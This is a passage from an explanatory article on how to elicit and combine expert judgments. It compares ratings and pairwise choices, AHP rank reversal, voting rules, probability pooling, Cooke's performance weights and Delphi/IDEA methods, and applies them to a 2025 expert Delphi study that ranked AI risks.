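The group's overall opinion was nearly the same under both methods, with a correlation of 0.98 for trustworthiness. Best–worst scaling made the group's average only slightly more reliable than ratings did, except in small groups. With eight judges of trustworthiness, the reliability of the average was 0.82 for best–worst scaling and 0.78 for ratings, and with 50 judges it was 0.97 and 0.96. Best–worst scaling would therefore do little to make the averages of a panel of several hundred experts more reliable. It would help more if researchers wanted to know how individual experts differ, or to split the panel into small groups by field.

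### Reliable is not the same as accurate

A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, but that doesn't make the answer accurate. People's impressions of how trustworthy a face looks were quite repeatable, but Burton and colleagues note that studies often find little or no link between such first impressions and a person's real character. Experts could likewise give the same answer each time about which AI risk is greatest and still be wrong.

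There is less evidence on accuracy. Five of the seven tasks in the experiments by Shah and colleagues had correct answers, and comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on all five. Por and Budescu found in both of their studies that probabilities derived from ratios between pairs were more accurate than direct estimates. In the second study, people first learned how often invented events occurred, which resembles judging from experience, but AI experts have no such experience of catastrophes.

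Most of the judges in these experiments were also members of the public answering online. The main exception was the reactor instructors. Comer and colleagues found essentially no difference between the two methods in the instructors' consistency or in agreement with estimates from other sources. They recommended direct estimates, partly because these were easier to use, but couldn't check accuracy because nobody had recorded how often the errors really occurred. Perhaps comparing helps less when judges know the subject well, as the instructors did, but that is only a guess from one study of 19 people.

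### What comparing costs

Comparing every pair takes longer than scoring each item. The reactor instructors could make about 100 comparisons in half an hour, enough to cover every pair among about 15 tasks. In the same time, they could directly estimate all 35 tasks, with lower and upper bounds. At those speeds, each expert in the Delphi study would need about 83 minutes to compare all 276 pairs of the 24 AI risks, but about 20 minutes to estimate all 24 directly.

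Experts can split the comparisons among themselves. If each of the 272 experts in that study compared 10 pairs, every pair would get about 10 answers and every risk would appear in about 227 comparisons. This relies on the experts having broadly similar views, or at least on the pairs being assigned at random. Ten answers also give little information about any one expert's views.

A researcher can leave out many pairs, as long as the remaining ones link all the items. Shah and colleagues worked out how the choice of pairs affects the error. Comparing all pairs works well, and so does comparing every item with one common item, which takes only 23 pairs for 24 risks. A chain, in which the first item is compared with the second, the second with the third and so on, is much worse because errors build up along it. When Shah and colleagues tested five layouts on Mechanical Turk with three of their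 tasks, comparing all pairs did best and the chain did worst.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. An expert may say that cyberattack is more likely than biological design, biological design more likely than mass persuasion, and mass persuasion more likely than cyberattack. No set of probabilities fits those answers. Comer and colleagues counted such circles for each expert and advised leaving out anyone whose answers contained too many. Separate ratings don't offer this useful check, because even careless ratings produce a consistent order. But a circle can also mean that the items are nearly equal, so a researcher who removes every expert with a circle may be removing people who see no real difference.

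Experts who think two risks are equally likely must still choose one if the question has no "equal" option. If they choose at random, the errors roughly cancel out over a large panel. If they all favor the item on the left or the one they read about most recently, the results will show a difference that none of them believes exists. Randomizing the order of each pair, as Comer and colleagues did, deals with the bias toward the left but not the bias toward recent reading. Allowing the answer "equally likely" and counting it as half a win for each side deals with both. The expert who judged the spacecraft's six battery faults used that option for every pair.

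### Saaty's analytic hierarchy process

Many organizations use pairwise comparison through the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. It breaks a decision into criteria, such as how likely a risk is and how severe it would be. People compare the options two at a time on each criterion and say how many times greater one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (absolutely greater). They compare the criteria in the same way. The method turns each table of ratios into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each option's weight on a criterion by the weight of that criterion and adds up the results for each option.

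Ratios give more information than simple choices. If the panel's first expert gave exact ratios for the likelihood of the four harms, the weights would be 0.43, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.36, the same as if she had divided 100 points among them. Ratios also allow a finer check for consistency. If cyberattack is three times as likely as biological design, and biological design is twice as likely as mass persuasion, then cyberattack should be six times as likely as mass persuasion. Under Saaty's usual rule, a table is acceptable if its inconsistency is less than a tenth of what random answers would produce. But Saaty's scale is too short for some risks. Expert 3 gave biological design 50% and cyberattack 5%, a ratio of 10, and the probabilities of rare catastrophes can differ by a factor of a thousand.

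In the 1980s, critics raised the more serious objection that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose an agency compares three risks and gives likelihood and severity equal weight.

| | Likelihood (ratio) | Severity (ratio) | Score with three risks | Score with a copy of biological design added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cyberattack | 6 | 1 | 0.40 | **0.31** |
| Biological design | 2 | 5 | **0.47** | 0.30 |
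| Mass persuasion | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Second form of biological design | 2 | 5 | | 0.30 |

With three risks, biological design ranks first. If someone adds a second form of biological design with the same likelihood and severity, cyberattack ranks first instead, even though nobody has changed their judgment of any risk. The order reverses because each weight is a risk's share of the total for all the risks listed. The new item raises the severity total from 7 to 12, which cuts the severity weight of biological design from 0.71 to 0.42. It raises the likelihood total only from 9 to 11, so cyberattack, whose score comes mainly from likelihood, loses less.

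Saaty and other defenders replied that a reversal can be legitimate when people judge options relative to one another. A buyer may value a painting less after learning that there are copies of it. For cases in which the order should stay fixed, they offered variants of the method, one of which divides each value by the highest on that criterion instead of by the total. In the example, biological design then scores 0.67 and cyberattack 0.60, with or without the copy. This protects against duplicates, but adding an option with a new highest value on a criterion can still change the order.

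The defense is reasonable for paintings but weak for risks, because the chance of a devastating cyberattack doesn't fall when someone adds another biological danger to the list. An agency that wants to know the expected damage can avoid the problem by multiplying likelihood by severity instead of adding their weights. Biological design then scores 10 and cyberattack 6, whatever else is on the list.

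## How much does the method of combining answers change the panel's verdict?

Pooling means combining several experts' answers into one result by a stated rule. In the invented panel, changing the rule alone can move automated cyberattack from first place to last. The questionnaire's format limits which rules a researcher can use. If each expert names only a top danger, the researcher can do little more than count votes. A full ranking also allows points for each place and head-to-head votes. Separate probabilities imply a ranking, so they allow all of these methods, and they can also be averaged in several ways.

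| Rule | A: automated cyberattack | B: biological design | C: mass persuasion | D: AI-run AI research | Place of cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | First |
| Points for rank (3, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 7 | 6 | 11 | Joint last |
| Rivals beaten head to head | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Last |
| Mean probability | 27% | 26% | 24% | 45% | Second |
| Median probability | 5% | 20% | 20% | 45% | Last |
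| Average log-odds | 17% | 24% | 22% | 45% | Last |

AI-run AI research ranks first under every rule except the vote. All three of its averages are 45%, because the experts' estimates for it range only from 40% to 50%. The averages differ most for cyberattack, on which the experts disagree most.

Two of the five experts put cyberattack at 60%, and their answers account for 120 of the 135 percentage points in the mean. The median is the middle of the five answers, so it would stay at 5% even if those two experts said 99%. For the third average, the analyst converts each probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability.

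On the log-odds scale, going from 20% down to 5% is as big a step as going from 20% up to 54%, because each changes the odds by a factor of 4.75. The other three experts' estimates of 5% therefore pull the log-odds average down sharply. If those experts had said 1% instead, the mean would fall from 27% to 25%, but the log-odds average would fall from 17% to 7%. This sensitivity is reasonable if the experts distinguish carefully between 1% and 5%, but risky if they use both numbers to mean "unlikely".

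### Merging rankings

The points rule in the table is the Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An item earns one point for every item an expert places below it, so its total equals its number of wins when the panel compared all six pairs.

An item's rank under the Borda count depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the questionnaire adds a second kind of cyberattack, which every expert places just below the first. The original cyberattack item now gets 11 points and biological design gets 10, so cyberattack moves from joint last to second. Adding a near-copy therefore helps cyberattack under the Borda count, whereas splitting it in two made it lose the lead when the panel voted.

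Head-to-head votes avoid this problem, because the result between two items depends only on how experts order those two. But majority preferences can form a cycle, leaving the group with no top risk even though every expert is consistent. If three experts rank three risks as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, two put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for merging rankings of three or more items has some such defect. In the version that Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021), in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, summarize, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

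- It works for any set of rankings.
- It doesn't rule out any group order in advance.
- Moving an item up in one expert's ranking never moves it down in the group's.
- The group's order of two items doesn't depend on how experts rank the others.
- No single expert always decides the result.

Not every panel runs into the problem the theorem describes. The invented panel's majorities are all consistent with the ranking D, B, C, A. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's 1962 rule would pick the same ranking, because it looks for the one that overrides the fewest of the experts' pairwise judgments, in this case 10 of 30. Finding that ranking can be very slow for long lists because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

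Ralph Keeney showed in 1976 that averaging judges' scores meets all of Arrow's conditions, provided that all the judges use the scale the same way. They are more likely to do so with probabilities than with importance ratings.

### Pooling scores and rankings together

Researchers who have both scores and rankings can use both. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno pooled them for a student paper competition held in 2007 by the operations-management society MSOM. Each of the 63 judges read three to five of the 58 papers, scored them on a scale up to 10 and ranked them.

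The organizers had defined the scores in words (a 7, for example, meant the minimum level for publication in a leading journal), but the judges still used the scale very differently. Two of them ranked paper 43 first among the papers they had read, but one scored its contribution to the field at 9 and the other at 4.5. Since each paper had only a few judges, one strict judge could greatly lower its overall score.

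The method chooses the set of group scores that disagrees least with the judges' scores and rankings. For scores, it compares the gaps between papers, so a judge who gives two papers 8 and 6 agrees fully with one who gives them 5 and 3, and a judge's general strictness has no effect. For rankings, it counts the pairs of papers in the opposite order, with a tie on one side counting as half. It rescales both measures so that scores and rankings have equal weight and judges who read more papers don't dominate.

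Pooling the scores alone put paper 14 ahead of paper 54, while the joint method put paper 54 ahead. Although their average scores were nearly equal, at 5.6 and 5.5, one of paper 14's scores of 5 came from a judge whose average score was 7.0, and paper 54's 5 came from a judge whose average was 3.6. Three of paper 54's four judges ranked it first, compared with three of five for paper 14.

Nobody knows the papers' true quality, so the competition can't show that the joint order was more accurate. But the method did flag papers that needed discussion, such as paper 10, which three judges ranked first and another ranked last. An expert panel would gain most from the method if each expert rated only part of a long list, because when everyone rates everything, differences in strictness don't affect the order of the averages.

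### Averaging probabilities

A linear pool is a plain or weighted average of probabilities. It is easy to explain, and it preserves sums. Suppose two experts both see a 50% chance that the first AI disaster will be either a cyberattack or a biological attack. One gives 40% to a cyberattack and 10% to a biological attack, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives each kind 25%, which adds up to the 50% on which both agree. Averaging log-odds gives each kind 21.4%, for a total of 42.8%, but it would give 50% if the list combined the two kinds into one item.

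Another advantage of the log-odds pool is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the experts' estimates are combined. Suppose a report leads all five experts to double their odds of a harmful cyberattack. If the analyst takes the mean of their updated estimates, the result is 36%. If the analyst takes the mean of the original estimates and then doubles its odds, the result is 43%. With log-odds, both methods give 29%. Pools with this property are called "externally Bayesian", after Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs.

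In a log-odds average, a single answer of 0% forces the result to 0%, even if the other experts give high probabilities. Analysts usually avoid this by not allowing answers of 0% or 100%, but then the result depends partly on the lowest answer they allow.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, use the numbers 0.01 and 0.99 to show how far apart averages can be. The ordinary mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is about 0.1. If these are two experts' probabilities for a yes-or-no event, though, the geometric means for "yes" and "no" must be rescaled to add up to 1. Both are about 0.1, so rescaling gives 0.5 again. This rescaled geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the experts' log-odds.

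### Pushing the result toward 0% or 100%

Any average of experts' estimates can be too cautious. Suppose five experts would each say 50% without evidence, and each finds one piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average, 70%, is right if they all found the same evidence. But if each found independent evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 should be multiplied together, which makes the group almost 99% sure.

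Analysts therefore sometimes extremize a pooled forecast, which means multiplying its log-odds by a factor α greater than 1. In the example, the right α is 1 if the evidence is shared and 5 if it is independent, and real panels presumably fall somewhere between. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a patient who takes five tests for a disease. If the tests tend to be wrong together, treating them as independent leads to overconfidence.

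With enough past forecasts, analysts can estimate the adjustment. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, used forecasts of 166 political events by more than 2,300 people. They pooled the forecasts in log-odds, allowed groups with different self-rated expertise to be over- or underconfident to different degrees, and rescaled the result to fit the outcomes. They report that the rescaled forecasts were well calibrated, including on events they had not used for the fitting. (Well calibrated means that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.)

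Forecasts of AI disasters have no such record, and it is unclear even whether the pooled figure should be adjusted up or down. With α = 1.5, the panel's log-odds average for cyberattack falls from 17% to 8%, because the formula pushes numbers away from 50%. But if the experts started from a 1% chance and raised their estimates based on independent evidence, the pooled figure should go up.

### Medians and ranges

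A similar choice arises when experts estimate a quantity, such as the damage from an attack. They often give a median and a range they are 90% confident contains the true value. Averaging the ends of the ranges is a mistake because the result can exclude every value the experts consider likely. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Averaging the two probability distributions keeps both ranges likely.

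The method of combining answers can change even a panel's single best guess. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports on 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions.

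### Giving some experts more weight

So far, every expert has counted equally. The best-known alternative, developed by the statistician Roger Cooke and often called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The experts, who don't know the answers, give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of these seed questions, usually 10 or so. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

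The calibration score measures how well the results match that pattern. With N questions, s_k as the share of true values in interval *k* and p_k as the expected share, the analyst calculates

T = 2N Σ s_k log(s_k / p_k)

The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a standard statistical approximation. On ten questions, an expert scores 0.55 if every range contains the true value, with half the true values above the expert's median and half below. The score falls to 0.10 with four misses, two at each end, and to 0.002 with six misses, three at each end. Going from four misses to six therefore cuts the score by a factor of about 50.

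Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions, then combines the experts' forecasts in a weighted linear pool.

In the first 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. But those comparisons tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. Fairer tests use some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined answers.

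| Test | Studies | Studies in which Cooke's weights won |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen (2008), leaving out one question at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Colson and Cooke, weights set on 80% of the questions | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, same method with more studies | 49 | 42 |

Clemen's result could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later ran two tests that also left out one question at a time. One found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights, but the other, which used more studies, did not. Colson and Cooke argue that this kind of test is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads, so the two experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail to test the pool, the other nine tosses favor the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance.

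Cooke's weights won in the larger tests because they gave narrower ranges, not because they were better calibrated. On questions that weren't used to set the weights, the average calibration score in the 49 studies was 0.43 for Cooke's weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke's weights still scored higher on the product of calibration and information, but the method is designed to maximize that product, so the test somewhat favors it. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies that is less open to this objection. In that analysis, the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth in 74% of cases, although the method doesn't reward accurate medians.

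### Can ten questions identify a good expert?

Critics doubt that a short test can measure expertise. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that Bolger and Rowe had ignored the large public record of experts' performance.

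Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) later tested this objection in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. They shuffled the answers within each of the 49 panels, so that each artificial expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If differences between experts were only luck, about 2 of the 49 real panels should have exceeded the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions on average calibration, but 20 did. So some experts are better than others at seed questions, though this doesn't show that a particular panel's ten questions identified the better experts.

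A newer objection is that seed questions often aren't independent. One panel on political violence had to estimate the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight world regions in 2016. If violence surged worldwide that year, a careful expert could get many of these questions wrong for that one reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that the panel's 21 questions carried as much information as about 11 independent ones, though this figure depends on the assumptions. All 15 experts Calleo scored had calibration scores below 0.001, and the method gave one of them 98% of the weight.

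The method often concentrates weight on a few experts. In Calleo's simulations with eight experts, the usual version, which applies a cut-off, relied on one or two of them and predicted new quantities about as well as equal weights, with errors between 6% lower and 1% higher. Without the cut-off, the weights spread across three or more experts and errors were 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. Correcting the scores for dependence made them fairer to individual experts but did not improve the forecasts.

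If one expert in the invented panel got all the weight, any of the four dangers could come first, depending on which expert it was. If two experts shared the weight equally, AI-run AI research would come first for nine of the ten possible pairs, all except Experts 1 and 2. Weighting is therefore much less likely to change a panel's verdict if it leaves at least two or three experts in the pool.

For AI risk, finding seed questions is the harder problem. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) says that seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the main questions and should preferably ask for predictions. Experts could predict next year's benchmark results or the number of reported cyberattacks, but nobody knows whether skill at this carries over to predicting catastrophes.

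### Letting experts revise their answers

In a Delphi study, experts see the group's answers and revise their own before researchers pool them. The answers are anonymous, which keeps senior or forceful people from dominating. Early Delphi studies aimed for consensus, though many recent ones do not.

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues) summarizes research in which Delphi rounds often improved experts' estimates but sometimes only brought them closer together without making them more accurate. Accuracy seems to improve only when the feedback includes the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

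The invented panel shows how agreement can mislead. Suppose the experts see only the group's mean for each danger, and each moves halfway toward it. The estimates for cyberattack change from 60% and 5% to 43.5% and 16%, so the disagreement halves although nobody has learned anything about cyberattacks. The mean stays at 27%, but the median rises from 5% to 16% and the log-odds average from 17% to 25%, which lifts cyberattack from last place to third. Publishing the first-round answers would let readers see this shift.

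The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group discussion to the Delphi method. Experts first look into the question and make a private estimate. A facilitator shows them everyone's estimates without names, and they discuss what the question means, what evidence they have and why they disagree. The experts don't have to reach agreement. Each makes a second private estimate, and the analyst pools these, usually with equal weights. For a probability, experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best estimate, so that they don't anchor on the best estimate.

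Hanea and colleagues refined the IDEA protocol in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Most questions had an answer within a year, so the researchers could check accuracy. Other reports are also favorable. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has helped experts predict which research findings would hold up when repeated. Its writers also helped develop the protocol, so independent trials would be more convincing.

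Hemming and colleagues combined IDEA with Cooke's weights on 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They found that the weights can improve on equal weighting but are not guaranteed to. They left decision-makers to judge whether any gain is worth the effort of writing and checking seed questions.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses IDEA to estimate the steps of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Data may soon be available to check the experts' estimates for some of those steps, such as the number of attempted attacks in a year. For a one-time catastrophe, discussion can still clear up misunderstandings about the question, but the evidence that discussion improves accuracy comes from much more ordinary events.

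## Do AI experts order risks the same way when they rate them and when they choose among them?

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study asked the same panel of experts to rate AI risks and to choose their top concerns. Three of the five risks that the experts rated most severe were also among the five they chose most often. Other risks ranked very differently on the two lists, and one went from 20th place to 8th. The study ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and was published in June 2026. It was not designed to test the two formats, so any explanation of the differences is partly guesswork.

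### One panel, two questions

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Most of the others nominated themselves through a public form. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

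Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they claimed to know about, on average about 8 of the 24. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, while 163 rated lack of transparency in AI systems. According to the data page of MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the question asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk between 2025 and 2030. Experts divided 100 points among five levels. A rubric defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form.

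| Level | Death and injury | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
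| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The researchers told experts to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. Experts answered once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new precautions against AI risks, and once for a scenario with cost-effective precautions. The researchers calculated each risk's mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results. A risk with all its points on "severe" would score 4, and one with its points spread evenly would score 3.

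For the other question, every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that most concerned them "about causing harm over the next 5 years", without ranking their picks. Saeri and colleagues explain that ranking 24 risks is tiring and produces a noisy order at the bottom, that officials often have to pick a few priorities anyway, and that people who tested the survey found ranking beyond the top few artificial.

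### The two orders

The table shows the risks that ranked in the top five on either question. It also includes overreliance on AI, which Saeri and colleagues give as their example of a mismatch.

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Place by mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Place by choice | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 1 | 22% | Joint 4 | 21.6% |
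| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 2 | 17% | Below 5 | |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3 | 21% | 1 | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 4 | 18% | 2 | 23.5% |
| False information | 71 | 5 | 13% | Below 5 | |
| Disinformation and influence | 96 | Below 5 | | 3 | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | Below 5 | | Joint 4 | 21.6% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 20 | | 8 | |

(The catastrophe figures in the first two rows add the published reduction under precautions to the published result, so each could be a point off.)

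Two unrelated orders of 24 risks would on average share about one risk in their top fives. The rating and choice orders share three, so they are clearly related. But overreliance ranks too differently in the two orders for them to match very closely. Even if the other risks matched as closely as the known ranks allow, the rank correlation would be about 0.91, and the true figure is probably lower. In the 1980 survey about children's qualities, it was 0.97.

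Neither order is precise near the top. The risks in third, fourth and fifth place for severity scored 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44, and precautions lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.53, so a gap of 0.05 means very little. The choice shares are also close. They match counts of 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 out of 213 people but don't fit a total of 272, so they probably come from the experts who stayed to the end. If so, weapons and cyberattacks led the two risks tied for fourth by 11 people, which could easily be chance.

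All five leading shares are about four or more standard deviations above the 12.5% that random picking would give. Yet almost three-quarters of the experts did not pick even the most popular risk, and Saeri and colleagues describe the result as dispersion rather than consensus.

The severity question alone can also produce two different orders. False information ranked fifth by mean severity, but its 13% chance of catastrophe was lower than that of misaligned AI (about 17%) or governance failure (about 14%), neither of which made the top five by mean severity. Experts expected false information to do considerable harm but not often to reach the highest level. The mean also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from level 3 to level 4 can be from 99 casualties to a million deaths. The catastrophe column is therefore a better guide than mean severity for a ministry concerned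 with the worst cases.

### Why the orders differ

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap on overreliance. Risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind because they are prominent, or experts may care about harms that the rubric doesn't fully capture.

The rubric explanation fits overreliance well. The study's definition of that risk includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but none of the rubric's ten kinds of harm covers loneliness or dependence. An expert who expected millions to become attached to chatbots would have had to assign a low level, unless they also expected deaths, financial losses or another harm on the list. When choosing top concerns, the same expert could pick overreliance.

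Saeri and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem with AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed. The rubric covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment, and experts' comments showed that this limit had affected their answers. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings to mean that experts thought it unimportant.

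The two questions also had different respondents. The average expert rated only eight risks, so each severity score comes from a different part of the panel, and experts who rate everything high can change the order. Suppose the whole panel would rate two risks the same, but the experts who claim to know about the first tend to rate everything half a point higher. The first risk would then score half a point higher than the second, which is ten times the gap between third and fifth place.

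People may also be especially worried about their own field, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and that could raise all the severity scores. But it does not seem to have determined which risks the experts chose. The most common specialties on the panel were lack of transparency, which 60% of the experts claimed to know about, and governance failure, which 57% did. Neither was among the five most popular concerns.

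"Concern" can also mean something other than severity. One expert picked three risks "because they're already materialising and set to worsen" and contrasted them with risks that depend on speculative breakthroughs. Someone who thinks this way may pick a moderate harm that is certain over a terrible one that is unlikely. Others may have picked risks that they think people neglect or that governments could do something about, neither of which a severity rating measures.

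That expert's picks also show how overlapping labels can affect the count. One pick was weapons and cyberattacks (4.2 on the study's list), but the expert's reason was phishing, cloned voices and impersonation, which fit better under fraud and scams (4.3). If the expert voted as the comment suggests, a worry about scams added to the share for weapons and cyberattacks, the leading risk. One comment doesn't show how often this happened.

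Overlap may also explain why the three information risks ranked differently on the two questions. False information that AI spreads by accident was in the top five by severity but not by choice, while deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality were in the top five by choice but not by severity. Some harm to public knowledge therefore ranked near the top on both questions, but under different labels. Merging the three risks would probably bring the two orders closer together, and the merged item might well have had the largest choice share, unless most of the experts who chose one of the three also chose another.

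Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or countries to develop AI, ranked second by severity but was not among the five most common choices. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. An expert rating the race separately can count every disaster it might lead to, but one with only three picks may prefer to name the disasters, particularly since the question asked about risks "causing harm".

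### Is there a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 risks?

The study's best-known result comes from the severity question. Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, adds that most risk-governance frameworks would consider such a probability intolerable. This argument depends on passing a threshold, so the level of the answers matters as well as their order.

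Partition dependence, the tendency to shift probabilities toward an even spread across the options, could have lifted some risks over the threshold, because an even spread over the five levels puts 20% on "catastrophic". In the simple model, with a weight of 0.7 on the expert's own belief and 0.3 on the even spread, an expert who believes the chance of catastrophe is 5.7% answers 10%.

Spreading points evenly can't be the whole explanation. If the experts had done that, the average severity of the outcomes below "catastrophic" would be 2.5. For weapons and cyberattacks, the published figures imply about 3.1, so the experts favored the more serious levels. They also lowered their estimates when they imagined precautions. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, so the pull toward 20% can't have added more than 7 points to the lower estimate.

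If we assume a weight of 0.7 for every risk and remove the equal share, the leading risks hardly change. Weapons and cyberattacks stay at 21% because their estimate is already near 20%, and power centralization falls from 18% to 17%. But false information drops from 12.8% to 9.7%, just below the 10% threshold, and any other risk with a published figure between 10% and 13% would also fall below it. The count of 18 risks above 10% is therefore less certain than the finding that several are well above it. The correction does not change the order of the risks because it treats them all the same way.

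All of this is a hypothesis, because every expert saw the same five levels. The researchers could have tested it by giving half the panel a four-level scale, for example with "negligible" and "minor" merged. An even spread would then put 25% on "catastrophic" instead of 20%, so if experts are drawn toward an even spread, that half would give "catastrophic" higher estimates.

### Whose 21%?

The experts' answers also varied widely. For weapons and cyberattacks, the mean was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. With 84 raters, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The answers were therefore not clustered around the equal share of 20%, which is further evidence against a strong pull toward it.

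A few very high answers may also account for much of the mean. The mean and the spread would be the same if a fifth of the experts had said 79% and the rest 6.5%, and the median would then be below 10%. The real answers were surely less neat, but the headline would be easier to interpret if it also gave the number of risks with a median above 10%. Saeri and colleagues report means and whole distributions, and they note that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

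The project presents its results in a way that makes the average easy to misread. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the interactive charts, describes the bars as showing "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". But each expert divided 100 points among all five levels instead of choosing one. A reader could wrongly conclude that 21% of the experts predict a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. The trade publication TechTarget wrote in *MIT study warns of major AI risk* that the survey "puts hard numbers behind a warning", which gives the estimates more authority than the researchers do. Slattery told Burnham that they were not saying "these things are definitely going to happen".

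### What counts as a catastrophe

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or any of several other harms, though many reports of the study mention only the deaths. The financial threshold is much easier to reach. If an expert added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year worldwide would be enough. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people testing the survey pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap, because a loss of $50 billion fits neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". They acknowledge that the kinds of harm within a level may not be equally bad.

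Some experts were unsure what to count as harm from AI. One asked in the comments whether to count all the harm that occurs when people use a flawed system or only the harm it adds compared with a world without AI. Medicine, for instance, already uses flawed formulas. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results online, a reader, Vasco Grilo, similarly asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not just AI. If they changed little, Grilo suggested, AI might only have become associated with existing risks. A separate rating of the same harms from all causes would answer this, but the survey did not include one.

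The 18 risks are not independent, so it would also be wrong to add them together or treat them as separate disasters. A race between companies could lead one of them to release a system with dangerous capabilities, which criminals then use for a cyberattack. That one disaster would count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, that chance would be 85%. If one event accounted for all of them, it would be no higher than the chance of the most likely risk, about 22%.

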